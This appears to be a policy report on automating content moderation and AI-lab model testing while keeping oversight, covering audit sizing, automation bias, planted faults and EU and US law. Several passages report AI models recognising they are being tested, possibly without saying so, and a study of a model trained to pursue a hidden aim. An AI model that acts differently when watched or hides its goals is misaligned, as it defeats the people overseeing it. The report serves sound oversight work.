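Making scenarios more realistic, by rewriting the seeds and using a program to reject implausible behaviour by the auditor, reduced the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47%. More than half of the problem remained, and the measurement missed any model that recognized a test without saying so. Anthropic's August risk report acknowledges that such unspoken awareness may be more common than the company believes.

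An automated tester can also share blind spots with the model it tests, as an automated grader can. This risk is greater for AI labs than for content moderation, where the program doesn't usually share training with the people whose posts it checks. Anthropic, for example, used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts for misbehaviour by Claude. Using models from several companies, as Petri does, reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

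The failures that labs fear most may be much rarer than hate speech and do far more damage each time. If a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks, testers have about a one-in-2,800 chance of seeing it in 362 ordinary conversations. They would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and users might give the model three million tasks in a day.

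A good red-teamer can greatly shorten the search by thinking of a situation in which the failure is likely. If the model fails once in a hundred tries in that situation, about 300 conversations are enough to find the failure. The right idea, whether from a person or from software, then helps as much as running ten thousand times as many automated tests.

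## Automating review while keeping the ability to check it

An organization that automates review can cut many of its reviewers and still find its own failures if it keeps its oversight capacity. Eight measures could help, some of which companies or researchers have tried, while the rest are proposals based only on reasoning.

| Measure | Loss it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Permanent random audit** | Faults go unnoticed | Good; Pinterest runs one |
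| **Side-by-side trial before a cut** | Nobody knows what reviewers contributed | Some, from Facebook and Meta |
| **Planted test cases** | Nobody knows whether checks work | Good, mostly from other fields |
| **Named owner for every safeguard** | Alarms go unanswered | **Proposal**, based on Twitter's experience |
| **Core team for each language or risk** | Rare cases get poor decisions | **Proposal** |
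| **Written reasons for hard decisions** | Judgment leaves with the staff | **Proposal** |
| **Staged cuts with conditions for reversal** | Mistakes are slow to undo | **Proposal**, with slight support from Meta |
| **Staffed channel for outside reports** | Warnings reach nobody | One clear case, at Twitter |

### Sizing a permanent audit

A company can work out how many decisions to recheck from the longest detection lag it will accept. The lag formula rearranges to n = 3/(Tpq), where n is the number of random audits a day and T is the longest acceptable lag in days. As before, p is the share of decisions the fault affects and q is the chance a reviewer recognizes it. The table gives the daily audits needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, if reviewers always recognize the fault.

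| Share of decisions affected | Within 30 days | Within 10 days | Within 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 1,000** | 100 | 300 | 3,000 |
| **1 in 10,000** | 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| **1 in 100,000** | 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

If reviewers recognize the fault only half the time, every number doubles.

At 30 seconds each, 3,000 audits a day take 175 hours a week, which is work for about five people and costs £120,000 a year at British wages. Noticing rare faults within one day instead of ten would take about 44 people, so a company that wants to be that fast probably needs an AI labeller, with people rechecking a random sample of its work.

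A single random sample is poor at finding faults in small languages, but sampling each language separately takes surprisingly few audits. Thirty audits a day in a language are enough to notice, within ten days, a fault that affects 1% of its decisions. Doing this in 80 languages takes 2,400 audits a day, fewer than the 3,000 in the main example. This assumes that a reviewer can recognize the fault from one case. Noticing a small rise in ordinary mistakes takes more audits.

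The remaining reviewers still have to look at harmful material, but those who audit a random sample of posts will see little of it. If one post in 1,000 is violent or graphic, five auditors sharing 3,000 posts a day will see about three such posts a day between them. Exposure is a much more serious problem for specialists in child abuse or terrorism, who would still see distressing material every day. Automation can reduce the number of specialists needed and remove known images from their queues, but somebody has to judge the new ones.

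### Auditors who agree with the software or lose practice

People who see a computer's suggestion tend to approve it, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Experience gave some protection, which is a reason to keep senior reviewers, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

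A company can keep the software from swaying auditors by hiding its decision until they have recorded their own, which takes almost no extra work. In the ordinary queue, the company may want to show suggestions because they save time, but it could still hide them on a random one in twenty cases. If reviewers remove 60% of posts when the software recommends removal, but only 45% of similar posts when the recommendation is hidden, the software is swaying them. The company would then need a second check to find out which decisions were right.

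Small audit teams may also lose practice, because most of what they see is harmless. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. An auditor looking for a rare violation could have the same problem, which would lower q and lengthen the detection lag.

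Wolfe and colleagues tested a remedy in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). Short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback reduced the volunteers' misses. A platform could give auditors similar sessions and let them spend part of each week on appeals, where hard cases are more common. Recognizing a veiled threat in a post differs from spotting a hammer in a picture, so the platform should test whether the sessions work for its own staff.

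### Planting cases with known answers

Planted cases can provide that test. Airport software already inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice them. If a platform plants 100 violations in its audit sample and auditors catch 80, q is about 0.8, with a plausible range of roughly 0.71 to 0.87. The platform should then increase its audits from 3,000 a day to 3,750.

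A company can also test the whole process by planting a fault in a test account and timing how long staff take to notice, judge and fix it. The test must not affect real users, and someone should know about it beforehand so they can step in if staff start shutting down a working system.

AI labs can test their reviewers by planting faults in models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed; it could talk to the model but couldn't inspect its internal workings or training data. This suggests that a lab should test its reviewers with the same access they have in their normal work. The three successes show that reviewers can find a planted fault when they know there is one, which is easier than noticing a fault nobody has mentioned.

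Planted cases become less useful as reviewers learn to recognize them and as real abuse changes. A company can write new ones from recent appeals and escalations and retire each after a few uses. It can also compare results on old and new cases. If reviewers catch 95% of last year's cases and 70% of this month's, results on the old cases overestimate how well reviewers catch current abuse. Writing 100 new cases a month at half an hour each takes 50 hours, about a third of one person's time.

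### Comparing people and software before a cut

Before a company lays off reviewers, it can have the software judge the same cases they do, without acting on the software's decisions. If the two disagree on 5,000 of 100,000 posts, senior reviewers can settle the disagreements in about 167 hours at two minutes each. They shouldn't know which decision came from the software. They should also recheck some of the other 95,000 posts, since software that learned from the reviewers may share their mistakes.

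The company has to pay for both systems during the trial, which is a reason to keep it short. But a type of case that turns up about once a month has only a 63% chance of appearing in a one-month trial, compared with 95% in a three-month trial. Rarer events, such as national elections, usually won't happen during any trial the company can afford, so it would have to test the software on old cases instead.

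A trial is useless if the organization will cut reviewers whatever the results. Facebook, for example, went ahead with the stripped-down version of Trending despite complaints from test users. Meta's tests of its newer AI systems are more encouraging, but the company has published only average results.

A side-by-side trial also leaves the company with a baseline for later comparisons, which The Washington Post lacked when it audited Trending.

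### Owners, core teams and written reasons

A company does best to find a new owner for each safeguard while the old one still works there. It lists every filter, alarm and access limit, and names an owner and a deputy for each. Before the old owner leaves, the new one triggers a harmless failure and confirms that the alarm arrives. Handing over 200 safeguards at half a day each takes 100 working days, spread over many people.

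Assigning someone a safeguard doesn't guarantee that they have time to look after it. After Twitter lost four-fifths of its safety engineers, dividing all the old safeguards among those who remained would have given each about five times as many as before. The company would need to drop some safeguards openly or keep more engineers. The case for assigning owners rests mostly on common sense, since no study seems to have compared companies that assign them with companies that don't.

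A company can keep a core team for languages and specialist risks. The team would handle appeals and escalations, label samples, and train recruits if the company has to expand again. Where there are few urgent reports, two people on weekdays and a shared night rota might be enough, rather than the five needed for round-the-clock cover. This mix of work would help keep the team in practice, though it is unknown how small a team can get before its judgment suffers.

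These teams can also record why they decided hard cases. Two sentences are often enough, such as "The number refers to a local gang. Leave it up when the post is about the bus route." Doing this for 50 cases a day at two minutes each takes less than two hours. The notes are more useful now than they were in 2016 because engineers can put them in a language model's instructions. A company could test the notes' value by giving new reviewers, or a model, the same old cases with and without them.

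Notes can't preserve reasons nobody was aware of, like the impurity in Fogbank. Managers may also prefer not to keep notes, because a leak or a lawsuit could make them public. Facebook's reluctance to list fake news sites suggests the risk of disclosure is a more serious obstacle than the time it takes to write the notes.

### Cutting in stages

A company that cuts a quarter of a team at a time can stop if something goes wrong. Each stage has to last longer than the detection lag, so if audits take ten days to reveal a fault, a week is too short to judge a cut. If the full cut would save £1 million a month, making it in four equal monthly steps instead of all at once gives up £1.5 million of savings.

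Before the first stage, the company should write down what would make it reverse course. It might restore a language team if recall falls by more than five percentage points, or if planted faults take more than ten days to find. Someone other than the manager who benefits from the savings should decide whether to reverse, because a manager under pressure can usually find a reason to treat a bad month as an exception.

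Meta's decision to stop planning a second wave of layoffs in 2026 is some evidence for making cuts in stages. But stopping a cut is easier than reversing one, because people who have left may have found other jobs. Keeping 100 departing reviewers available for three months at half of a £2,000 monthly wage would cost £300,000. No platform seems to have tried this, and the pandemic recoveries are only indirect evidence that it would work.

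### A channel that outsiders can use

Twitter fixed its broken image filter only after Stanford's researchers found someone to tell, which is the clearest argument for keeping staff who answer outside reports. These staff need to be able to tell a report of a broken system from an ordinary complaint, and they need the authority to wake an engineer. At many companies, one or two people with a night rota could do this. A monthly test message from an unfamiliar address would show whether anyone is reading the reports.

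A public address may attract thousands of complaints about individual posts, so known researchers and charities need a separate route. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to prioritize reports from "trusted flaggers", expert organizations that national regulators have approved. But that system covers only illegal content, and a researcher who discovers a faulty filter may not belong to an approved organization.

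### What the law requires of platforms

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report figures on moderators and accuracy in each official language every six months, and to pay for an independent audit every year. Platforms must also tell users whether software was involved in a decision against them. When a user complains about a decision, the platform can't settle the complaint with software alone, and qualified staff must supervise the process. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring human review, but it sets no minimum time per complaint, so a platform might try to comply with a few people who approve hundreds of the software's suggestions an hour.

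The staffing figures have already shown cuts, including X's reductions in the number of moderators and the EU languages they cover. But the Act's reporting rules cover people who moderate content and don't require a count of the engineers who maintain filters.

Australia's eSafety Commissioner writes its own questions for companies, so it can ask about engineers, which is how the loss of Twitter's safety engineers became public. One-off notices arrive after the event, and a company may answer late or badly. In July 2024 eSafety therefore told eight services, including Apple, Google and Meta, to report on child sexual exploitation every six months for two years. Repeating the same questions makes a decline easier to spot, provided the company counts its staff the same way each time.

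### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organizations that use them must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Facebook's new Trending reviewers lacked that authority. Under the Act, overseers also need to be aware of automation bias.

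These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its author updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, exam marking and policing.
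- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

The delay happened partly because standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. The first of those standards, which covers quality management, came out only in October 2026.

Even then, the oversight rules will not cover most of the work that platforms and labs have automated. The Act will require an employer that screens job applicants with AI to give someone the power to overrule it, but it won't require this of a social network that removes millions of posts, because Annex III doesn't list content moderation. A lab's internal use of automated graders isn't a high-risk use by itself either.

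### Whether labs must disclose how many people test their models

No law appears to require an AI lab to publish how many people test its models. The EU comes closest to regulating the testing itself. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to document how they did it. A Code of Practice adds detail, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that it is voluntary.

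Companies that sign the Code agree to assign responsibility for oversight and provide adequate resources, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They publish summaries of their safety reports only when needed to reduce risks. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies following the Code, has separate headings for qualified evaluation teams and adequate evaluation resources. A regulator could therefore learn much about a lab's testers that the public never sees.

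AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most advanced models, focusing on safety plans, transparency and incident reports. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these laws with a US federal draft from June 2026, whose rules are largely similar. Under the draft, a developer would have to publish its risk assessments before releasing a model and say how far outsiders were involved, but it would not have to disclose the size of its own testing team.

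Federal proposals have since become stronger, though none was law in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main ones:

| Bill | Who would check models | What it could reveal or require about staff |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Independent organizations | Outside auditors could examine who is responsible for safety |
| **MONITOR Act** | Independent organizations, with government approval before release | No known duty to publish the number of testers |
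| **SAFE AI Act** | Government evaluators inside companies | Government could set levels of human oversight |

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which its sponsor has since revised, would require a developer to list every language its model supports, but not the languages its testers speak. The annual audit report would have to name the people who carried out the audit, but would not have to state how many people tested the model. Auditors could ask about the testers, since they would have access to the company's staff and records. They would also have to assess whether the senior staff responsible for the safety plan have real power to carry it out, which is a version of the test for control owners.

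The SAFE AI Act could affect staffing more directly. It would let the government's AI testing center require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Regulators could use that power to demand a minimum number of testers, or a person's approval before an AI system changes its successor's training. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also promises more transparency from labs, but the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months. A lab could replace its whole testing process several times in that period.

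Layoff laws may reveal some cuts sooner. Connecticut now requires employers that give notice of a mass layoff to tell the state whether the layoff is related to their use of AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum. The June federal draft would have required 60 days' notice and an estimate of AI's share of the job losses. Neither rule targets safety staff, and a lab that dismissed ten red-teamers would probably fall below the threshold for a mass layoff.

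A law that required labs to report how many testers they used would need to require other figures too, because headcount doesn't show how much testing was done. Five testers working for two months put in about 220 person-days, more than the 200 from twenty testers working for ten days. Regulators would learn more from the hours spent on each major risk, the languages testers worked in, and the share of planted faults they found. The share of faults found would be the most useful figure, because a lab couldn't raise it by hiring testers without giving them work.
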